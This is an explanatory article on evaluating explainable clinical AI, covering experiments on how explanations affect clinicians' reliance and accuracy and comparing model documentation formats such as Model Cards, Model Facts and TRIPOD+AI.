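Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, built a system that helps doctors distinguish between similar rare nerve and muscle diseases and links its claims to published papers. They reported that it fully addressed 12 of the 14 checklist items. They marked the other two, causal validity and bias, as partial because they had not formally tested either, and explained what was missing.

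Some of the 12 are generous. The robustness item is about how a team combined several explanation methods, but its entry includes the panels of language models and clinicians that scored the system's answers. A panel of judges doesn't make an explanation more robust. The correctness entry includes the finding that 99% of 200 audited claims did not contradict the paper they cited. It leaves out a much less favorable finding that Ahmed and colleagues report elsewhere, that the cited abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims. For nearly all the rest, the abstract was on the right topic but didn't state the claim.

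Rotbei, Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, trained models to tell low from high blood sugar in diabetic patients at 11 Spanish emergency departments. They write that their evaluation follows CLIX-M, but some of the principles they cite, such as "simulatability", are not CLIX-M items. Practising clinicians reviewed the models' reasoning, but the researchers report no ratings on the four-point scales in their evaluation.

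The study also shows that a plausible explanation proves little. The best models were right 74% of the time with 20 inputs and 70% with five. In those two analyses, 74% and 70% of the patients had low blood sugar, so a program that predicted low blood sugar for everyone would have done as well, and one of the models did this. Some of the others had learned something, since they detected up to 44% of the high blood sugar cases.

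Rotbei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the patterns reflect real clinical mechanisms rather than coincidence. Their models linked high white blood cell counts to low blood sugar. One study they cite in support connects high counts with the body's response to low blood sugar, but others connect them with diabetic crises caused by high blood sugar and with poorer glucose control. The researchers could therefore have found support for a link in either direction. In a stricter check, clinicians would write down the direction they expect before seeing the model's.

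In both cases, the developers decided for themselves what counted as satisfying an item, and CLIX-M has no rule against this. An outside reviewer could fix part of the problem by scoring each item from the evidence alone.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan a Delphi process in which experts from universities, companies, regulators and clinical practice vote on the items over several rounds and see one another's responses between rounds. They expect trials at several institutions to follow as more people use the checklist. It quickly gained an entry in the EQUATOR Network's library, *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025). The entry makes the checklist easier to find but contains no mention of validation.

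No results from the Delphi process or from a validation study seem to have appeared by December 2026. In August 2026, Barki, Chouchen and colleagues still wrote in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* that no validated instrument measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance. A useful first study would have several independent teams score the same explanations with the checklist and check whether their scores are similar. A second could test whether explanations with higher scores lead to better decisions.

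## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Testing whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions requires giving them cases with known answers and comparing their decisions with and without it. Good experiments of this kind are rare. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it identified as most rigorous tested 118 non-experts.

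### Three groups and some wrong advice

A test needs at least three groups of clinicians. One group works without AI, another sees the AI's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right alone and 80% with a prediction and an explanation. Without the group that sees only the prediction, nobody can tell whether the prediction alone would have raised their accuracy to 80%.

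Researchers can randomly assign each clinician to one of the three conditions, or have every clinician work under all three. The second design needs fewer people because it compares each clinician with themselves, but the order of the conditions should vary across clinicians. If the explanation always comes last, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

The test also has to include some wrong advice, because otherwise a clinician who accepts all the recommendations without checking them gets a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, included only cases where the advice was correct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

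Deciding how much of the advice should be wrong is harder. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a 2021 trial with 22 doctors at a Japanese university, in which the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the right one in 8 of 16 cases. That gives researchers many errors to study, but doctors who notice so many may trust the tool less than they would trust one used on their ward.

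If the tool in a study makes errors at a realistic rate, each doctor sees few wrong recommendations, so the study needs many doctors. Suppose an explanation cuts the share of wrong advice that doctors follow from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 290 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each doctor sees four wrong recommendations, each group needs more than 70 doctors, and even more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The median study in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues had about 16 participants in total. A sensible compromise is to include more errors than the tool really makes, report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and then weight them by the tool's real accuracy.

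Researchers can also make the explanation wrong while leaving the advice unchanged. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then with an explanation as well. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions to produce false explanations. Experts checked that none matched a rare but plausible situation, and the doctors weren't told about the shuffling. If doctors follow the AI's dose as readily with false explanations as with real ones, they aren't using the explanations.

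The table lists what to measure.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that are right, separately for right and wrong advice | Whether the advice caused the decision |
| Errors corrected | Share of wrong first answers that doctors correct after right advice | Harm from wrong advice |
| Right answers abandoned | Share of right first answers that doctors give up after wrong advice | Benefit from right advice |
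| Weight of advice | How far a numerical answer moves towards the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Time | Seconds from opening a case to deciding | Whether the time was well spent |
| Trust and confidence | Ratings by the clinicians | Whether the tool deserves them |

The most direct measure of automation bias is the share of correct answers that clinicians abandon after seeing the machine's advice, because they would have been right without it. Researchers can calculate this share only if clinicians record an answer before they see the advice.

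### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how much the advice moved it:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

If a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood, sees advice to order 6 and changes the order to 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the doctor didn't change the order, and a score of 1 means the doctor fully adopted the advice. A negative score means the doctor moved away from the advice. The formula doesn't work when the doctor's original order matches the advice, so researchers leave those cases out.

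The formula doesn't include the right answer, so the score is 0.75 whether the doctor moved closer to it or further away. If the patient needed 6 units, the doctor went from 4 units short to 1 unit short, but if the patient needed 3, the doctor went from 1 unit short to 2 units too many.

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision*, used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood for patients before surgery. Working from sets of six written cases, the doctors made a decision, saw a tool's recommendation and decided again. They used three versions of the tool, which showed the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and a clinical explanation. The table shows their average weight of advice.

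| Doctors | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The clinical explanation made the most difference to senior doctors. They moved about a third of the way to the advice when they saw the result alone, and almost three quarters of the way when they also saw the explanation. The difference was smaller among fellows and could be due to chance.

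Doctors in surgical departments barely changed how closely they followed the advice, with averages of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58. Yet their trust scores rose clearly, from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the clinical explanation. A team that had measured only trust would have expected these doctors to follow the advice much more closely.

The study's abstract reports acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not accuracy, and it doesn't say whether any of the advice was wrong. If all the advice was right, the doctors who moved towards it made better decisions. If some was wrong, the clinical explanation may also have led them to order the wrong amount of blood more often. The results are good evidence that doctors follow advice more when it comes with a clinical explanation, but not that the explanation improved care.

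### Adding the right answer

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured weight of advice and also tested whether clinicians were right to follow the advice. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage and with a model's estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw heat maps and matching parts of images from the model's training data.

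The researchers judged reliance by whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Suppose the true age is 200 days and a sonographer first estimates 180. If the model predicts 195, moving towards it is appropriate reliance, and staying put is under-reliance. If the model predicts 150, moving towards it is over-reliance, and staying put is appropriate. The measure counts any movement, even a single day, so it helps to report weight of advice as well.

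| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Time per image (seconds) | – | 17.2 | 19.6 |

The estimate helped a great deal, but none of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations but did not trust the model more.

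The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate with them, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from these individual results, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations might well be useful and the sample of ten too small to show it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would.

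The model's average error was only 9.4 days. Clinicians would have done better if they had followed it more closely, and under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance in the last stage. This may be because the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, and they have no training in judging gestational age by eye.

### Trust is a poor substitute

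Many studies have measured only whether explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that tested this with practising clinicians. Trust rose in five studies, did not clearly change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The five favourable studies are weaker evidence than they appear, because two were surveys of clinicians' opinions and a third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

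One of the two mixed studies asked 41 medical practitioners about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, clinicians skipped explanations they found redundant or complex, or used explanations to confirm what they already thought.

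Trust also depends heavily on whether the clinician agrees with the AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 study, explanations raised trust by 17.5% on average. But trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. When the AI showed low confidence in its answer, trust was almost the same as when it showed high confidence (6.96 and 6.95), even though low confidence should have made the clinicians more careful.

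A trust questionnaire is still worth including if researchers compare clinicians' ratings for correct and incorrect advice. If an explanation raises both ratings equally, it has made clinicians trust the tool more without helping them tell when it is wrong.

### What a heat map adds to a prediction

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them in training, between October 2021 and February 2022. Each looked at up to 25 brain scans and judged whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. They judged each scan first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map meant to explain it. The researchers had compared 16 heat-map methods and chosen the one that described the model most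 faithfully.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The AI was right on 88.0% of the scans, so the surgeons were about as accurate with its help as it was alone. The researchers also traced 759 decisions through the three steps.

| | Alone | After prediction | After heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, surgeon right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
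| AI right, surgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong, surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| AI wrong, surgeon wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the AI's prediction, surgeons corrected 36 of their 94 errors and abandoned 8 of their 50 right answers. So they accepted its advice 38% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent before they saw any explanation.

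The heat map then changed only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. The surgeons had already answered twice when they saw it and may have been reluctant to change their minds again, so it might have had more effect if it had appeared with the prediction. But Jin and colleagues also note that the maps marked regions of the scan without describing any clinical feature in them, so showing them earlier might have made little difference. A surgeon who disagreed with the AI could see which regions it had used, but not why they supported its prediction.

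*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a seriously faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

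Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell sharply when they used models that the researchers had deliberately biased to rely on irrelevant information. The explanations revealed this fault, for example by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, but University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

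This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a model's faults from visual explanations. The explanations were faithful enough to reveal the problem, but a clinician still had to notice the highlighted area, realise that it was unrelated to the lungs or heart, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

### Explanations from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clear benefit from one kind of written explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a language model. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three formats:

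- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each;
- a "chain of thought", which gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group, 7.2 points higher than those who saw the single diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list was clearly better than no AI.

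Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed its advice only partly support this.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

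The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. The list was dangerous because radiologists usually followed its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But radiologists who saw almost no reasoning rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the chain of thought.

Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed some of its answers and made its advice more accurate. The chain of thought was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. It still did best when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but they point out that this excludes the cases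 where the advice made the most difference. A fairer test would give every group the same diagnosis and change only the explanation.

Each of the four groups also had only about 25 radiologists, and the chain of thought was wrong in just four cases. Radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have shown that the list was the most misleading.

In dermatology, written explanations had very different effects on lay people and doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026 under a new title. Participants saw the AI's answer either with only its confidence, with a heat map, with similar images, or with a written explanation from a language model. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first.

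In one experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right on ten and wrong on two. Overall, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
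| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong. It cited real criteria for melanoma, such as an irregular border, for photographs where the feature was only partly present or hard to see, but it rarely described features that weren't there.

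The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name up to three possible skin diseases for each of 12 photographs, without a list of options. They put the right disease first 11.5% of the time without AI and 33% of the time with it. Wrong advice from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe for MIT News, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. On average, the written explanation improved accuracy by 8.1 points less, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the written explanation than without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a specialist.

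### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments seems to come from differences in how often the AI was right, how much the clinicians knew, what form the explanation took, and whether the clinician or the AI answered first.

#### How often the AI was right

An explanation that makes advice more persuasive will help in an experiment where most of the advice is good. In the melanoma task, the written explanation beat the bare prediction by 4.8 points when the AI was right and fell behind it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the net benefit of adding the explanation is

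$$4.8p-6.5(1-p)$$

The explanation helps only when *p*, the AI's accuracy, is above about 58%. At the 83% used in the experiment, the explanation adds about 3 points. If the AI were right half the time, the explanation would subtract almost 1 point. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a worse AI in the same way, and it treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole. But whether the same explanation helps can depend on the model's accuracy, so a hospital can't assume that a result obtained with one model will hold for another.

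#### What the clinicians knew

People need relevant knowledge to check an explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that novices may treat the explanation as a further reason to believe the AI. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is less impressive than it looks, because they were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with and had few right answers to lose. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so a physician who copied its answers would have scored far above 33%. With AI, the right disease was among the physicians' three answers about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. This is under-reliance, though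 it may also be reasonable caution.

Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong. This definition does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all two or three of those cases wrong and being labelled deferential. The finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice may therefore come partly from the definition.

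Specialist knowledge can also make an explanation unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed an experiment that used marked-up X-rays. The marks made 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but gave no clear benefit to 106 radiologists, who presumably could already see what the marks showed.

#### What form the explanation took

People tend to find a written argument easier to follow than a heat map or a chart, which is an advantage if the argument is right. This ease may explain why doctors in the blood study moved further towards the advice when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP chart, and why the written explanation had the largest effects on lay people in both directions.

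Small differences in wording may also matter. The radiologists did best with a written argument for one diagnosis and followed wrong advice most often with a written list of five diagnoses. So "language-model explanations" is too broad a category to test, and a team should test the exact format it plans to use.

#### Who answered first

If doctors see the AI's answer first, they may look for evidence that supports it. In the dermatology experiment, the share of doctors who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw a written explanation before giving their own answer. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

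The evidence for this is weak. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either physicians or lay people. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite, with suggestions helping most before doctors had formed their own hypotheses. A suggestion that arrives late may not change a doctor's mind about a wrong diagnosis.

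Asking doctors to record their own judgment before they see the tool's advice is still a good default when there is time, because a hospital can then count how many errors the tool corrected and how many right answers doctors abandoned because of it. The delay would be hard to justify for an alert that a patient is about to deteriorate. Zewe describes a variation in which the doctor gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

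### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

Besides automation bias, the experiments with sonographers, neurosurgeons and radiologists showed another problem: clinicians with AI did no better than the AI alone, and often did worse. If a system is much more accurate than its users, requiring it to agree with them can do more harm than good.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which questions to ask and tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%. Park (2026) reports for the Korean news site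 iNews24 that there were 304 difficult cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22% of them right.

Suppose a hospital accepted the system's diagnosis only when the doctor had independently reached the same one, and otherwise used the doctor's. The final diagnosis would always be the doctor's, so the system would add nothing. In 100 of the difficult cases, the doctors would be right in 36. Only the system would be right in at least 47, and only the doctors would be right in at most 17. For the emergency cases, the rule would discard at least 33 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases.

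Few hospitals would adopt such a rule openly, but requiring an explanation to match the doctor's own reasoning can have a similar effect. A doctor who has settled on the wrong disease is likely to find the reasons for the right one implausible. The more often the system is right when the doctor is wrong, the more good advice the doctor will reject under this requirement.

These figures probably overstate the cost in real care. The cases were simulated, and the study "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Park repeats an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, rather than generalists, normally handle such difficult cases. A simulated patient also has no findings beyond the case file, while a doctor at the bedside may notice a paralysed arm that nobody has recorded. Microsoft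 has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Doctors also have good reasons to want to agree with a diagnosis before acting on it, since they answer for the result and have to explain it to the patient. A hospital can respect that without always deferring to the doctor's first opinion, by treating disagreement with the system as a reason to gather more evidence. For example, it can order a test that would distinguish the two diagnoses or ask a second doctor who hasn't seen either answer. This takes staff time, and a system like Microsoft's would produce many disagreements, so it makes most sense where the test is cheap or the wrong treatment would be dangerous.

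To decide how much weight to give the system, the hospital needs to know whether the doctor or the system is usually right when they disagree. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. In the glioma experiment, the surgeon and the AI disagreed 144 times at first, and the AI was right in 94 of those cases (65%). Surgeons who always kept their own answer would have been wrong in those 94 cases and right in the other 50. A hospital can collect the same figures for its own tool by running it without showing doctors the output, recording both diagnoses, and checking the disagreements once the true diagnosis is known.

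## Telling clinicians what a tool was built for and where it fails

A team at Duke University built a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die during the hospital stay. The team wanted doctors to use it to start early conversations about palliative care and treatment goals. During planning, someone asked whether doctors could also use the score to decide who gets an intensive care bed.

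Using the model's score to decide who gets an intensive care bed could have been dangerous. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* explains that the model predicts death at any point in the stay, and that some patients survive because of treatment they receive during the stay. A patient could have a low score because similar patients had gone to intensive care and recovered. A doctor who refused the patient a bed because of that score would be withholding the care that had made the score low. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had the same fault.

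A clinician could not have discovered this limit from the model's accuracy, which was good, or from a chart of its inputs, so the team put a warning on a one-page fact sheet. It later developed the sheet into a label called Model Facts. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the label, which is meant to tell clinicians "how, when, how not, and when not" to use a model's output.

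### Three documents for different readers

Model Facts is one of three well-known formats for describing a model. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed an earlier one, the Model Card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A Model Card is a one- or two-page record for any kind of machine-learning model. It is mainly for developers, although the proposal also mentions regulators and potential users. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the two original examples were for a smile detector and a toxic-language detector.

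TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers publishing studies of clinical prediction models. The original 22-item TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015, after reviews found that such studies often left out key details, including the target population and even the content of the model, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) updated the checklist to cover machine learning, and it now has 27 items.

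| Document | Main readers | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Card | Developers | Model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, caveats | What to do about an output for a particular patient |
| Model Facts | Clinicians who use the tool | Name, place and version; summary; how the model calculates the score; validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings | Size of the training data; which patients the developers included and excluded |
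| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers, reviewers and readers of journals | Data, participants, outcome, inputs, missing data, analysis, performance, limitations | Directions for use on a ward; the software around the model |

A paper can satisfy every TRIPOD+AI item and still describe a bad model, because the checklist covers how fully researchers report a study and doesn't set a standard for the results. Clinicians may also never see the paper. Sendak and colleagues point out that people often use models without consulting the literature, and therefore want information about a model to accompany it.

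The example label in their paper is for a sepsis model. It warns clinicians not to use the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against letting the score assign treatment automatically.

The label applies to one version of the model in one place. A hospital that adopts the model from elsewhere needs a new label with its own results, much as hospitals keep their own records of which antibiotics work against local bacteria. Sendak and colleagues also want a committee to approve the model and its label, as hospital committees do for medicines.

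### What clinicians and AI experts thought of them

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) reports what eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts thought of all three formats. A researcher filled in each format for the same model, and the participants commented on the formats one at a time in interviews that Mingels and Penders later reanalysed.

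The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. One clinician preferred TRIPOD+AI for background and Model Facts for applying the model in the clinic. Several found it reassuring that TRIPOD+AI resembled a journal article, though some said they might as well read the whole article instead. No one found their favourite sufficient by itself, and the participants asked for a combination.

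#### Patients like this one

Clinicians wanted to compare their own patients with those in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out. One gave the example of a model that doesn't apply during pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and said doctors would forget such limits in practice.

Technical terms can hide the information clinicians need. Clinicians said the TRIPOD+AI entry on "class imbalance" was very important but too technical. Developers normally use that term when one outcome is much rarer than another, for example when only 5% of patients develop sepsis. But one clinician thought it referred to the mix of patients, and asked whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer (an early stage of spread to the lymph nodes) would suit an N2 patient. To answer that, the clinician would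 need a table of patients by cancer stage rather than a count of outcomes.

The clinicians also wanted to know the size of the training data so they could judge the model's reliability. Size is a weaker guide than they supposed, because when an outcome is rare, the number of patients who had it matters more than the total, and even a very large dataset can come from hospitals unlike their own.

#### Performance they could use

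Clinicians knew what the AUC was but had trouble applying it. One said a model with an AUC of 0.88 isn't good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. The experts agreed that developers pursue a high AUC and can overlook clinical usefulness. They also wanted the tool to show how uncertain it was, so that clinicians could recognise unusual cases.

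Several clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. Developers can't answer that alone, because it depends on the drawbacks of acting and what happens if nobody acts.

#### Warnings that name the danger

All three formats have room for limitations, but the experts complained that developers describe them too vaguely. They also admitted that someone without clinical training can't easily tell which limitations are critical. The Duke warning about intensive care came out of a discussion of how clinicians would use the score, and such discussions are probably the best way to find these warnings.

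Mingels cites a case of misuse involving INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. One study instead used it to guide decisions about patients' first treatment, and the tool's recommendations were inadequate. A specific warning such as "Do not use before the patient has completed treatment" might have prevented this, but a general one such as "performance may vary in other populations" would not have.

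The experts thought it safest for the software to refuse to make predictions outside its scope. Clinicians were divided. One argued that some 72-year-olds function better than people in their 60s, so the clinician should decide whether to apply an age limit.

The doctor can see that the patient is unusually fit, but the model may receive only the number 72, so the doctor's judgement doesn't make the prediction any more reliable. A better reason for letting clinicians override the limit is that they can treat the prediction as weak evidence. Pop-up warnings are a possible compromise, although several clinicians expected people to ignore them.

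#### A summary first, with more on request

Clinicians said they were curious about new tools but had little time to read about them. They wanted a short summary inside the software, with links to the details and the validation studies. They also wanted presentations and practice sessions, preferably on a day when they could start using the tool.

The study is decent evidence of what is wrong with these formats, but weaker evidence of which is best. The clinicians all saw the formats in the same order, and the formats differed in layout as well as content, with one using bullet points, another a narrative and another a table. All eight clinicians worked in specialist or academic hospitals. The researchers had invited 26, and eight of the 18 who declined said they had no time. The people who declined for lack of time might have had stricter views about length.

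### Why an AUC doesn't help with an alarm

Suppose a tool looks for a condition that affects 5% of patients, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In 1,000 patients, it works out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. This share is the tool's positive predictive value, and it is what a nurse needs to know when an alarm appears. The general formula is

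$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Most of the alarms are false even though the tool is right about 90% of healthy patients, because there are 19 times as many healthy patients as sick ones.

An alarm still raises the chance that the patient has the condition from 5% to about 30%, which may well justify an examination but probably not a risky treatment. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

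Nobody can work out these figures from the AUC, which, as Sendak and colleagues note, takes no account of how common the condition is. If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, moving the tool to a ward where the condition is more or less common changes the chance that an alarm is correct but doesn't change the AUC.

| Patients with the condition | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
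|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

The nurses in the invented deterioration example would accept up to five false alarms for each correct one. This tool would meet that limit on the ward with a 5% deterioration rate, where it produces about 2.4 false alarms per correct one, but not on the ward with a 1% rate, where it produces about 12.

Two tools with the same AUC can also perform differently on the same ward. For a tool that gives only a yes-or-no result, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the tool above has an AUC of 0.85. A second tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has the same AUC. In the ward with a 5% rate, it would miss 5 patients instead of 10 but raise 190 false alarms instead of 95. The better choice depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how much time the staff have.

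The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. If a developer accidentally halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the screen would show a 20% risk for a patient whose risk is 40%.

The AUC doesn't belong at the top of a page for nurses, but it is still useful to developers. It measures how well a model ranks patients, so a developer can use it to choose between two models before anyone has set a threshold.

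### Rewriting a technical entry

The left column below is an invented but fairly typical description of a sepsis tool, using the same figures. The right column gives what a nurse or doctor would need to know from each entry.

| Technical entry | Clinician's version |
|---|---|
| Binary classifier for sepsis onset within 12 hours | Estimates whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. It does not predict who will die or who needs intensive care. |
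| Training cohort: 48,000 adult inpatient encounters; ICU and obstetric encounters excluded | Use it for adults on general wards. Do not use it for children, pregnant patients or patients in intensive care. The model has not learned from any. |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90, prevalence 0.05 | Of 1,000 patients on these wards, 50 develop sepsis. The tool flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 patients who do not develop sepsis. |
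| PPV 0.30 | About 3 alarms in 10 are right. Examine the patient. Do not start treatment because of the alarm alone. |
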